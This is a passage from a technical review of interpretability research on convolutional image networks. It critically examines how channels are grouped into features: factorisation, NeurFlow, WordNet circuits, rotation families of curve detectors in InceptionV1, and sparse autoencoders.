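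These numbers depend on the method as well as the network. For parts and materials, scores fell when more than eight channels were available, although extra channels can't remove information. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the fall to unstable training. The figure for colours may largely reflect the threshold. Broden has eleven colour names, so a colour fills about 9% of pixels on average. Covering that area would take at least 18 channels, each active on a separate 0.5% of pixels, whatever the channels represent.

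Channels also contribute to more than one concept. Channel 66 of conv5 is active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it contributes to all three. In conv1, about 15% of the channels were each the best match for at least 20 concepts in the pixel task. Some sharing is unavoidable in that layer because there are more than ten concepts per channel, but many channels in other layers were not the best match for any concept.

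### Groups within one image

Net2Vec can only find combinations for labelled concepts. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a method for finding groups without labels, using GoogLeNet's activations on a single photograph. The method was meant to give people something they could take in at a glance.

The method arranges a layer's activations in a table with one row for each position and one column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table, $A$, as the product of two smaller ones:

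$$A \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ lists how much of each channel one group contains. Each column of $W$ lists how strongly one group is present at each position. An algorithm searches for the non-negative entries of $W$ and $H$ that minimize the squared difference between $A$ and $WH$.

Take an image with four positions and a layer with three channels.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Strength of group A | Strength of group B |
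| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Channels 1 and 2 are always active together, in the ratio 2 to 1, so group A is (2, 1, 0). Channel 3 varies independently and makes up group B, (0, 0, 3). Two groups reproduce the table exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\4&2&0\\0&0&3\\2&1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

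Ruling out negative numbers makes this answer unique, apart from the order and scale of the groups. If negative numbers were allowed, the groups could also be (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 3), and position 3 would be the second group minus the first. Those groups would be harder to interpret, because channels 1 and 2 would have to cancel out to explain a position where only channel 3 is active. Olah and colleagues report that, in their experience, non-negative groups seemed more independent and more meaningful than unconstrained groups, but reproduced the activations less efficiently. They did not measure this.

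The algorithm computes the groups from a single image, so they apply only to that image. Suppose a second photograph has a position with activations (0, 1, 3), where channel 2 is active without channel 1. Group A contains both channels in a fixed ratio, so the closest the two groups can get is (0.4, 0.2, 3), which loses most of channel 2's activity. Olah and colleagues therefore calculate new groups for every image. Each group summarises what the network did with one photograph and is not a lasting part of the network.

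They also point out that the analyst decides what the groups should preserve. Their example factorises the activations, but one could instead factorise the gradients, to show what would change the network's output, or the attributions, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to it. These choices can produce different groups for the same image.

### Groups that hold across images

To get groups that stay the same from image to image, an analyst can put the positions of many images into one table. The algorithm must then find one list of channels for each group that works for all the images. If the position (0, 1, 3) is added to the example, two groups can no longer reproduce the table exactly, so the analyst has to allow a third group or accept some error.

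In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied this idea to language models, with pieces of text in place of image positions. They allowed negative numbers in a group's description but not in its strengths, and kept only the largest entries in each group. A language model described the concept in the texts each group responded to, then wrote new sentences with and without it. More than three quarters of the groups matched the sentences with the concept better than those without it.

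Shafran and colleagues also amplified each group while the model was writing, to see whether the text moved towards the concept. The groups did better in this test than directions from sparse autoencoders. Groups for the days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day added a few of its own. These results come from language models, so they are only indirect evidence about convolutional networks. For vision, Shafran and colleagues cite earlier studies in which factorisation isolated parts of images such as eyes and noses.

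### NeurFlow: following groups from layer to layer

A group of channels in one layer gets its input from the layer below, which may have groups of its own. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, built a procedure that finds groups in several layers of a convolutional network and estimates how strongly each influences those above it. They call a channel a "neuron". The procedure works on one class at a time, starting from its output:

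1. Cut images that the network assigns to the class into about 2,500 patches of three sizes. The 50 patches that activate a channel most are its "concept".
2. For a target channel, look in the layer below for up to 16 "core" channels whose removal would most change the target's top 50 patches. Then treat each core channel as a target and repeat the search one layer down.
3. Sort each core channel's 50 patches into clusters that look similar to the network, so that a polysemantic channel gets a separate cluster for each thing it responds to.
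4. Compare the clusters of different channels. Channels with similar clusters form a group, and one channel can belong to several groups.

There are about 8 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 16 core channels from 512, which is too many to test, so the procedure estimates each channel's importance with integrated gradients. It raises the activations of the lower layer from zero to their actual values in 50 steps, measures at each step how sensitive the target is to the channel, averages the results and multiplies the average by the channel's activation. The strength of the link between two groups is the sum of these scores over their channels, after rescaling. Finally, the language model GPT-4o describes the patches of each group.

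#### Does it find the channels that matter?

Cao and colleagues tested the procedure on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. They removed a target's core channels and measured the fraction of its top 50 patches that stayed in the top 50. A lower fraction means that the core channels matter more. For each of 50 targets per layer, they repeated the measurement with 100 random sets of the same number of channels. Removing the core channels gave a lower fraction on average in every layer, and the few random sets that gave an even lower fraction did so by a negligible margin.

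They then found that switching off the core channels damaged the network's predictions for 50 classes more than switching off the same number of random channels. In layer 5a of GoogLeNet, removing the core channels reduced accuracy to almost zero, while removing random ones had hardly any effect. Keeping only the core channels preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones, and the loss was negligible when the limit was 20 or 24 channels per target instead of 16. Because the limit applies to each target separately, the full set in a layer can be much larger. With a limit of 16, it can include up to 16 × 16 = 256 channels two layers below the output.

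Random channels are a weak baseline, because many channels have little to do with any given class. A stronger baseline chose the core channels by the size of the weights between two layers. Compared with this baseline, NeurFlow's choices scored 0.082 lower in ResNet-50, or about four patches out of 50, and 0.013 lower in GoogLeNet, or less than one patch.

The importance scores also predicted the effect of removing channels. When a single channel was removed, the correlation between its score and the change in a target's patches was above 0.6 in every layer of both networks. The correlation declined as more channels were removed together, which is a problem for a method about groups, although Cao and colleagues consider it good enough for small sets.

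These tests all check how core channels are selected, not how they are divided into groups. A test of the grouping would compare switching off one group with switching off the same number of core channels drawn from different groups. If the groups are real, switching off a single group should damage one feature, while switching off the mixed set should slightly damage several. Cao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

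#### Bees and petals

Cao and colleagues' best evidence for the groups themselves comes from the class "bee". Kim and colleagues had concluded from image captions that a ResNet-50 was biased towards labelling pictures of flower petals "bee". Captions show only that petals and the label "bee" occur together, so Cao and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. In a late layer they found one group for pink petals, one for green backgrounds and one for bees.

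Cao and colleagues measure how active a group is by dividing each channel's activation by its maximum and taking the geometric mean. For three channels at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.19, so one inactive channel gives the whole group a low score. Most images that the network misclassified as "bee" had high scores for the petal and green-background groups. When they switched off those groups, the network stopped predicting "bee", whereas switching off random channels changed almost nothing.

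They also listed the images for which switching off a group lowered the "bee" output most. For the petal group, these images showed petals. This links the group's meaning to its effect on the output, which is close to what Freiesleben's two conditions require. Cao and colleagues also tested groups for "bald eagle" and "great white shark". Switching off these groups also changed the predictions substantially, and the images with the largest drops resembled the groups' own patches. However, three classes are a small sample, and the researchers judged the match by eye.

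### Grouping channels by the dictionary

Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, grouped channels by the meanings of their labels. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, so that a cat is a feline, a feline is a carnivore and a carnivore is an animal. The hierarchy also let them add broader labels. Pixels labelled "cat" or "dog" must show an animal, so they could test channels for "animal" even though Broden had no such label. The added labels raised the number of object concepts from 672 to 1,177.

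One study linked two channels in different layers if the channels' concepts were similar enough in WordNet, and called each connected set a circuit. One circuit in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes had 27 channels that matched six words for clothing, including "shirt", "trouser" and "sweater". Removing all 27 lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points on "clothing store", 6 on "gift shop" and 5 on "dressing room". The network counted as correct if the right scene was among its top five answers.

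For comparison, Massidda and Bacciu removed only the channels that matched "jersey", the most common concept in the circuit. Accuracy on "clothing store" fell by 0.05, and the five most affected classes now included "hardware store" and "castle". They take this as support for the larger group, but removing fewer channels should do less damage anyway. A better control would remove 27 channels that match unrelated words.

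The labels are also uncertain. For this circuit, a channel matched a concept if its active region covered at least 30% of the concept's pixels, regardless of where else it was active. A channel active on 0.5% of all pixels can therefore match a concept that fills 0.05% of them, even if 97% of the channel's active region lies outside the concept.

Grouping channels by meaning and grouping them by activity have different weaknesses. WordNet would group a channel for shirts with one for trousers even if the network never used them together. It would not group petals with bees, which are far apart in its hierarchy, even if a network trained on photographs of bees on flowers relied on both. If the two methods independently produced the same group, that would be better evidence for that group than either method provides alone.

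### Other reasons why channels fire together

#### Things that occur together in photographs

Two channels may be active together because the things they detect usually appear together. Suppose every position in the image from the factorisation example had activations of either (2, 1, 3) or (4, 2, 6). A single group with all three channels would then reproduce the table exactly. If channels 1 and 2 respond to a pillow and channel 3 to a bed, the group would mix two concepts, and this could not be detected from the activations.

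Net2Vec's results contain signs of this. Fong and Vedaldi compared the weights for different concepts, using a measure on which 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction. When the task was to classify images, the closest concepts to "bedroom" were "headboard" (0.90) and "bed" (0.85), and the closest to "dog" was "muzzle" (0.73). These things appear together in photographs. When the task was to mark pixels, the closest concept to "dog" was "cat" (0.81). Both sets of weights come from the same layer of the same network, so which concepts were grouped together depended on the task the researchers set. Even the closeness of "dog" and "cat" may be partly an artefact, since the weights for "dog" were never trained to exclude photographs of cats.

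The remedy is to test a group on images that show the things separately, such as flowers without bees and bees without flowers. Cao and colleagues came close to this with images that the network wrongly classified as "bee", which show that the petal group can be active without a bee. Cutting the images into patches also helps, because a small patch may contain a petal and nothing else. But all the patches come from images that the network assigned to one class, so a group that seems to respond to petals in these patches might respond to something broader in other images.

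#### The number of groups

Each of these methods has a setting that affects how many groups it finds. In the factorisation example, three groups, one per channel, reproduce the table as exactly as two do, so the error can't show that two is the right number. With real activations, the error usually keeps falling as the analyst adds groups, without reaching a clear end point. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) sorts the positions of an image in VGG-16 into clusters with similar activations and fixes the number of clusters at eight. In the WordNet study, a loose similarity threshold joins everything into one circuit, and a strict one leaves few connections.

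NeurFlow sets the number of clusters for each channel with the silhouette score, which is high when patches resemble others in their own cluster more than those in the nearest other cluster. This is less arbitrary, but the search starts at two clusters, so it splits the patches of every channel, even one that responds to a single thing. The method therefore can't identify a channel as monosemantic.

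One control is to repeat the analysis with other settings and images and check whether the same groups return. Another is to shuffle each channel's activations separately, so that any remaining groups must be due to chance. Cao and colleagues varied the number of patches from 30 to 190 and found that, on average, at least 14 of the 16 core channels stayed the same. The choice of channels was therefore stable, but they did not report whether the groups were too. Shafran and colleagues got similar scores with 100 to 400 groups in their language models, so the average quality held up, but this does not show that the groups stayed the same.

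#### Information that the network does not use

A combination with 256 adjustable weights can pick out information that is present in a layer but does not affect the network's output. Net2Vec tests its combinations on new images, which guards against memorising the training examples but not against this problem. Colour is a likely example. Combinations matched some colours up to four times as well as the best single channel, with improvements starting in conv1. Even random filters preserve a good deal of colour information, so a fitted combination might detect "red" in a network that had learned nothing.

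One control is to fit the same combinations to an untrained network and see how much of the score remains. Another is to remove the fitted direction from the activations, as Zhou and colleagues did with random directions, and check which predictions change. The main text of *Net2Vec* reports neither control. Its results therefore show that a combination of channels carries information about a concept, which is a form of coactivation, but not what function the combination serves in the network.

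NeurFlow and the WordNet study did remove channels. Massidda and Bacciu also fitted directions to concepts, but for these they used gradients to estimate the influence of one direction on another. Directions for related animal concepts had a positive influence on each other, and the average influence fell to zero when they assigned the concepts at random. This control supports the links between the directions, though it doesn't show that the network's answers depend on them.

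How strongly channels fire is a poor substitute for removing them. In VGG-16, Xiong and colleagues took pairs of channels from different layers and used removal to calculate how much of the output depended on both:

$$C = f - f_{\setminus 1} - f_{\setminus 2} + f_{\setminus 1,2}$$

Here $f$ is the output for the correct class, and the subscripts mark which channels are missing. Over 100 images, the correlation between $C$ and the summed activations of the pair was 0.0005 for channels and 0.16 for clusters. The group's own measure of relevance, which follows the output back through the network's weights, had a correlation with $C$ of 0.53 for channels and 0.40 for clusters.

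## Channels with rotated copies of a filter: curve detectors in InceptionV1

Grouping channels by their activity can miss channels that belong together. A channel for curves that bulge upwards and one for curves that bulge downwards are seldom active at the same position, so factorisation is unlikely to combine them, even if they detect the same shape at different angles. Researchers at OpenAI found ten such curve channels in InceptionV1, the 2014 image classifier also called GoogLeNet. They grouped the channels because rotating an image shifts the response from one channel to the next, and they found that the channels' weights are also roughly rotated copies of each other.

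### Ten channels, one feature

The ten channels are in an early layer, mixed3b. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes them as responding to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. It calls each one a neuron, as most papers on this network do, but each is a channel that applies the same filter at every position.

In the main test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Detectors*, 2020) rotated photographs that activated one of the channels and recorded how all ten responded. Each channel's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred angle, and as one channel stopped responding, another started.

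If the ten channels were evenly spaced, their preferred angles would be 36 degrees apart. Let $R$ rotate an image $I$ by 36 degrees around a position, and let $a_k$ be the activation of channel $k$ there. The result of the test would then be

$$a_{k+1}(RI) \approx a_k(I)$$

with channel 1 following channel 10. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, point out that this is a form of equivariance, the property that weight sharing guarantees for shifts. A shift of the image moves the activations to new positions, while a rotation around one position moves them to other channels.

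The test helps rule out labels that fit only the top images. For example, many of the photographs that most activate channel 379 show clocks. A clock detector should still respond to a clock turned upside down, but this channel stops responding and another starts. But the test can't show that the shared feature is a curve, because ten channels for some other shape with a direction would also pass.

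### How well does "curve" fit?

To identify the shared feature, Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves so they could vary angle and curvature separately. These simple drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the channels responded to curves with a wide range of radii.

The curve detectors also responded partly to straight edges at the right angle. When the researchers drew corners, a channel responded if either side of the corner lay along its preferred curve, and it responded more as they rounded the corner off. The responses to edges and corners therefore look like partial matches with a curve, unlike a polysemantic channel's responses to unrelated features. The drawings also exposed a weakness in the detectors, whose activation moved by several standard deviations after changes in angle or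 curvature that a person can barely see.

The results for photographs were less clear. Nick Cammarata labelled over 800 of them for channel 379 without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves at the preferred angle, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images with no curve. The images that activated the channel strongly reliably contained curves. But the channel is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Strong activations are so rare that, judging by these labels, most curves in ImageNet activate the channel weakly or not at all.

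The group then weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, to measure how much each kind of image contributes to the channel's average output. Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%. The group suspects that the remaining 45% comes from labelling errors and noise. For each photograph, they computed a picture of the previous layer's inputs that drove the channel, and many of these pictures showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This check is not fully independent, because the inputs come mainly from earlier detectors for curves and lines. A picture built from them might show a curve where the photograph has only a few disconnected edges.

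The label "curve" still has better evidence than most. This study examined one channel's whole range of activations and found mostly weaker versions of the same shape, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues found that people's predictions got much worse below the strongest activations.

### Families by size, colour and mirror image

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance* also describes relationships other than rotation. InceptionV1 has circle detectors of many sizes, with the small ones in early layers and the large ones in later layers. Other channels detect one hue surrounded by its opposite, and the hue varies between channels.

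Some families vary in both hue and orientation. A colour-contrast channel detects one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Swapping red and green in a channel that detects red on the left and green on the right gives the same result as rotating it by 180 degrees, so the family has fewer distinct members than the number of hues multiplied by the number of angles.

In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirror-image pairs are common, such as channels for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts. This may be because dogs in photographs face both ways but are rarely upside down. The paper also counts channels for short and long snouts as a family. This is a looser use of the idea, because no simple image operation turns a short snout into a long one.

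### The same rotation in the weights

A filter in the first layer takes its input from pixels, so rotating it only means moving its weights. Let $R$ turn positions around the centre of the filter, and measure $u$ and $v$ from that centre. The filter $w_b$ is a rotated copy of $w_a$ if

$$w_b(c,\,R(u,v)) = w_a(c,\,u,\,v)$$

for each colour $c$. The edge filter with (−1, 0, 1) in every row responds where an image gets brighter to the right. A quarter turn clockwise gives the rows (−1, −1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and this filter responds where an image gets brighter towards the bottom.

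Deeper in the network, the inputs are channels that may themselves respond most strongly at particular angles. Suppose a second-layer channel detects the lower right corner of a dark square. Its two positive weights are for a vertical edge above the centre and a horizontal edge to the left. The table shows these weights and how a quarter turn clockwise should change them.

| Second-layer channel | One step above the centre | One step to the left | One step to the right |
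| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original corner | input channel "brighter to the right" | input channel "brighter downwards" | none |
| Correctly rotated | input channel "brighter to the left" | none | input channel "brighter downwards" |
| Only the positions rotated | input channel "brighter downwards" | none | input channel "brighter to the right" |

The second row detects the lower left corner of a dark square, which is the original corner turned clockwise. In the last row, a horizontal edge lies above the centre and a vertical edge lies to the right, so the edges no longer meet at the centre. A correct rotation must both move the weights and replace each input channel with its rotated counterpart.

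*Naturally Occurring Equivariance* expresses this rule in one equation:

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

Here $a$ is a neuron in one layer, $b$ is a neuron in the next, $W_{a \to b}$ is the weight between them, and $T$ replaces each neuron with its transformed partner. For a rotation, the partner is generally at another position and in another channel. The weight depends only on the relationship between the two neurons, so two curve detectors 90 degrees apart should have the same weight between them whichever way the first one points.

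The weights of the curve detectors roughly follow this rule. Many of their inputs are simpler curve detectors in mixed3a, the previous layer. *Zoom In* shows the 5 by 5 grid of weights between an early detector and a later one at the same angle. The large positive weights form a curve, so the later channel adds up evidence for small pieces of curve along its preferred curve. The weights from early detectors at the opposite angle are negative along the same curve. Across four channels with preferred angles 90 degrees apart, the whole pattern rotates with the preferred angle.

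This is less clean than it sounds, partly because the researchers chose those four channels for their clear weights and evenly spaced angles. The network also has no single 5 by 5 grid of weights between these layers. It first combines the channels into a smaller number, applies a ReLU and then applies 5 by 5 filters. To get a single grid, the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU.

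The equation also covers channels that have no preferred angle, since rotation leaves them unchanged. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. Their inputs are channels that detect fine detail or smoothness equally at every angle, so all the detectors share the same inputs and only the positions of the weights rotate. Conversely, a circle detector has no preferred angle but combines curve detectors that do. The same rule applies to mirror images. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other, and later channels combine them to detect heads facing either way.

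Writing the weights by hand is a stronger test of whether someone understands them. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues hand-set the weights of a small artificial network, using the method they believed InceptionV1 had learned. Its channels responded to drawn curves roughly as the originals did across a range of angles and radii. This shows that the method is enough to detect curves, but the many small weights they left out may still have an effect in InceptionV1.

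Freiesleben requires a functional role. The weights show that later channels for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors in the expected places, which is good evidence that the curve detectors are used one layer up. The path to the network's final answers is much longer, and *Zoom In* doesn't report which classes the network would recognize less well after removing all ten channels.

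### Learned, guaranteed and imposed sharing

The equation also describes an ordinary convolution. If $T$ is a shift, it moves each neuron to a new position in the same channel, and the two weights are equal because the network stores them as one number. If $T$ is a rotation, training has to find similar values separately for each channel. Nothing keeps them equal, so the family can have missing members or a member with a connection that the others lack. Someone who studies one curve detector and assumes that the other nine work identically could therefore make mistakes.

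A designer can also impose the rule. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) describes how several years of work on building other symmetries into networks culminated in Cohen and Welling's group convolutional networks of 2016. "Group" here is the mathematical term for a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. It does not refer to feature groups or to the divided channels of grouped convolution.

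For a group of 16 rotations, the layer has 16 copies of every feature. Let $x_c(p,s)$ be the input from feature $c$ at position $p$ in the copy turned by $s$ steps. The output of feature $k$ in the copy turned by $r$ steps is

$$a_k(p,r) = \varphi\Big(b_k + \sum_c \sum_s \sum_q w_k\big(c,\; s-r,\; R_r^{-1}q\big)\; x_c(p+q,\,s)\Big)$$

where $q$ is the displacement between the two positions, $R_r^{-1}$ turns it back by $r$ steps, and the differences $s-r$ start again from 0 after 15. The weight depends only on the angle between the two copies and on the displacement as seen from the output copy. If everything turns together, neither changes. Two sets of 16 channels joined by 5 by 5 filters have 16 × 16 × 25 = 6,400 weights in an ordinary layer, but only 16 × 25 = 400 here.

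The imposed rule is exact only for quarter turns, which move every weight on a square grid onto another grid point. For steps of 22.5 degrees, the designer has to interpolate, so the copies match only approximately. The rule also requires the network to keep all 16 copies of a feature, even if photographs rarely show it at some angles.

#### A network with 16 rotations

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues trained such a network on ImageNet to see whether it would learn the features they had found in InceptionV1. Half of its channels came in sets of 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to respond the same way at every angle. In mixed3b, the researchers found counterparts of several InceptionV1 families: detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bulges, and fur that parts in a particular direction.

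The design guarantees the rotated copies, so only the patterns being copied are informative. Training again produced a curve, a boundary and a patch of parted fur. Olah and colleagues call this a successful prediction, but it is a fairly weak one, since they matched the features by eye and a large layer offers many chances to find something familiar. They also did not try to tune the network, and they called its test accuracy "abysmal". The experiment therefore can't show whether imposed rotations help or harm recognition, or whether a network that classified well would have learned the same patterns.

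They hope such designs will make networks easier to study, because a researcher could study one filter instead of 16 rotated copies. This would help most in early layers, where most features seem to have rotated or recoloured versions.

### Angles that no channel covers

The ten curve detectors are unevenly spaced. A plot of their responses against angle shows two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to "double curve" channels in the same layer, each of which responds to curves at two very different angles and so covers some of the missing angles.

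A double-curve channel is polysemantic, and superposition offers one explanation for it: the layer may encode curves at the missing angles as combinations of channels. A sparse autoencoder can search for such combinations. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. Let $x$ be the list of activations of all $N$ channels at one position. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, define the autoencoder by

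$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i\, d_i$$

The first step turns $x$ into a longer list $z$ of $D$ numbers. The second multiplies each entry $z_i$ by a direction $d_i$ in the layer and adds up the results to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity in $z$, which pushes most entries to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

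The autoencoder uses the same weights at every position of a convolutional layer, so each entry produces a grid, just as a channel does.

#### Gorton's missing curves

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on five early layers. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image, favoring those with large activations because most of an image is background that hardly activates the channels. Training on each layer used 5 billion sets of activations, including repeats. The number of dictionary entries was twice the number of channels for the first layer, four times for the next two, and eight times for mixed3a and mixed3b.

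Gorton then showed the entries the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some entries in mixed3b closely matched the known curve detectors. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at angles where no curve channel peaked.

The autoencoder also divided double-curve channel 359 into three main entries. Two each responded to a curve at a single angle, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increased, the highest activation of the double-curve entry fell and those of the two single-curve entries rose. If the two curves usually appeared together, a larger penalty should favour one entry for both, since that would need less total activity. The opposite happened, which is some evidence that the two curves are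 separate features.

Other channels split similarly. A mixed3b channel for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. A channel in an earlier layer that nobody had managed to classify contributed to entries for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edge-like patterns.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers these cases as examples, without measuring how often the entries are clearer than the channels. The drawn curves are a good test of coactivation for the new curve detectors. The paper doesn't test the new entries' functional role by removing them from the network and recording what changes.

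#### An autoencoder that includes the rotations

Finding families by hand is slow, so Gorton's *Group Crosscoders* builds the rotations into the method. It uses 16 rotations of each image and 16 mirrored versions. The autoencoder receives only the original image's activations but has to predict the activations for all 32 versions. Each entry therefore has 32 lists of output weights, one for each version.

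Rotating a feature then amounts to rearranging the 32 lists. If rearranging one entry's lists for some rotation makes it match another entry, the two detect the same thing at different angles. The same method shows how symmetrical a feature is. Gorton compared the lists within single entries from mixed3b and found that a curve detector's lists matched again only after a full turn, while a line detector's also matched after 180 degrees, as expected, since a line looks the same upside down.

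On a two-dimensional map, the entries formed clusters that largely matched families earlier researchers had described. Gorton reports that an ordinary autoencoder gave less distinct clusters. The new map was based on the similarity of each pair of entries at whichever rotation made them most alike, while the ordinary autoencoder's map didn't allow for rotation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the measure of similarity.

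### Many curve features or one?

The missing curve detectors may be partly a product of the penalty. Suppose a layer has one channel for curves at 0 degrees and one for curves at 40 degrees, and a curve at 20 degrees activates both at 0.6. An autoencoder with one entry for each channel can rebuild this exactly, with a total activity of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. A third entry, pointing halfway between the two channels, can also rebuild it exactly, with an activity of only $0.6\sqrt{2} \approx 0.85$.

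Training will favour the third entry, so the researcher finds a detector for 20 degrees. But the layer has only two channels, and later layers might read the angle from their relative activations. The activations don't require a separate feature for 20 degrees, and with more entries available, training would produce detectors for 10 and 30 degrees for the same reason.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happened in InceptionV1. It describes the curve channels and Gorton's entries as fragments of one continuous representation of angle, and argues that the number of fragments depends on the method. The paper proposes an autoencoder that sorts its directions into blocks and limits how many blocks are active at once. Within an active block, the entries can take any values. In the example, one block covering both channels could represent every angle from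 0 to 40 degrees.

They gave each block 16 dimensions and found one that stayed active for drawn curves at all angles. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's output traces a closed loop. They described the loop as a sum of waves:

$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big(A_\omega \cos \omega\theta + B_\omega \sin \omega\theta\big)$$

Here $m(\theta)$ is the output for a curve at angle $\theta$, and $m_0$ is its average. The wave with $\omega = 1$ repeats every 360 degrees, so it distinguishes all angles. The wave with $\omega = 2$ repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for opposite curves, and the wave with $\omega = 3$ repeats every 120 degrees. These three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together.

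Fel and colleagues suggest that channels whose response repeats after 180 degrees pick up the second wave. Some early curve detectors fit that description, since Cammarata and colleagues found that those in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves at the opposite angle. But the higher waves may have a simpler source. One slow wave can't describe a channel that responds only within a narrow range of angles, so a set of narrow curve detectors would produce the higher waves too. The same activity can therefore be described either as ten detectors or as one loop.

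Choosing between ten separate features and one continuous loop would require evidence about how later layers use the curve channels' activity. Ten is a meaningful number if circle detectors depend on those particular channels, but the loop is the better unit if another set of channels tracing it would work equally well. The continuous description has the practical advantage of leaving no gaps to explain.

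The number of entries also depends on how sparse the description has to be. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tests this with artificial activations made by adding up points from known continuous shapes. An autoencoder with 512 entries was best at describing each shape with a compact set of entries when about four could be active at a time. With many more active, redundant entries responded at every point and each became less specific. The best setting for InceptionV1 may be different because its activations are not built this way. Even so, a count of curve detectors is not very informative without the settings that produced it.

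### Later layers and other networks

Curves suit this kind of study unusually well because they are easy to draw and only a few layers separate the channels from the pixels. Channels in the next layer, mixed4a, are harder to interpret. Channel 406, for example, looks like a detector for upward curves that also responds to two other orientations. The photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector for tilted circles, though they acknowledge that this is a matter of judgement.

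Work on later layers has concentrated on InceptionV1's branches. From mixed3a onwards, each layer sends its input through several parallel branches with different filter sizes and then joins their channels. Earlier researchers had found most of the curve detectors in the branch with 5 by 5 filters, and Gorton at first trained the mixed3b autoencoder on that branch alone. When Gorton later included all branches, up to about 80% of an entry's positive weight was in the 5 by 5 branch, and the entries most concentrated there were disproportionately curve detectors. Many other entries were spread over several branches. An autoencoder trained on only one branch will miss part of them, so the choice of channels affects which features it finds.

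In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) used sparse autoencoders to follow the branches through the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. These autoencoders covered whole layers and had 16 entries per channel. They kept the 32 largest entries at each position and set the others to zero, instead of penalising total activity. In mixed4a, the entries concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch responded to complex shapes. In mixed4b and mixed4c, they often responded to animals in particular poses or positions, and in mixed4d and mixed4e to particular kinds of animal. Colour features in mixed4d tended to be in the branch with 1 by 1 filters, which makes sense because detecting colour doesn't require comparing neighbouring positions.

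Bozoukov also traced a path from entries for animals facing left and right in mixed4b to a single entry in mixed4c, much like the paths for dog heads. The paper describes that entry in one passage as detecting animal faces and in another as detecting animals near the bottom of the image, so its meaning is uncertain.

The evidence that it belongs to the 5 by 5 branch is also thin. About 40% of the size of its direction lies in that branch. If size means geometric length, a direction that weights every channel equally would have a share of $\sqrt{1/8}$, or about 35%, in a branch with one eighth of the layer's channels, which is the proportion in mixed4c. Some of the reported shares are higher, but the paper gives examples without a baseline of this kind.

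*Zoom In* reports similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet-50, and in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal because it does not come from a systematic comparison. It is also unclear whether newer training methods preserve clean channels. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet greatly reduced the number of detectors that Network Dissection found in its last convolutional layer, but Olah and colleagues found cleaner first-layer filters in a version of InceptionV1 that uses batch normalisation. Curve detectors lie much closer to the first layer than to the last.

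## Splitting a channel that responds to unrelated things

Channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 responds strongly to digital clocks and to cauliflower. These have little in common, whereas the two curves that activate a double-curve channel are at least the same kind of shape. A sparse autoencoder might separate the clocks from the cauliflower, but it replaces the layer's channels with learned directions and only approximates their activations. Some researchers have instead kept the channel and sorted its inputs, assuming that different channels in the previous layer drive its responses to different things.

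### One concept or two?

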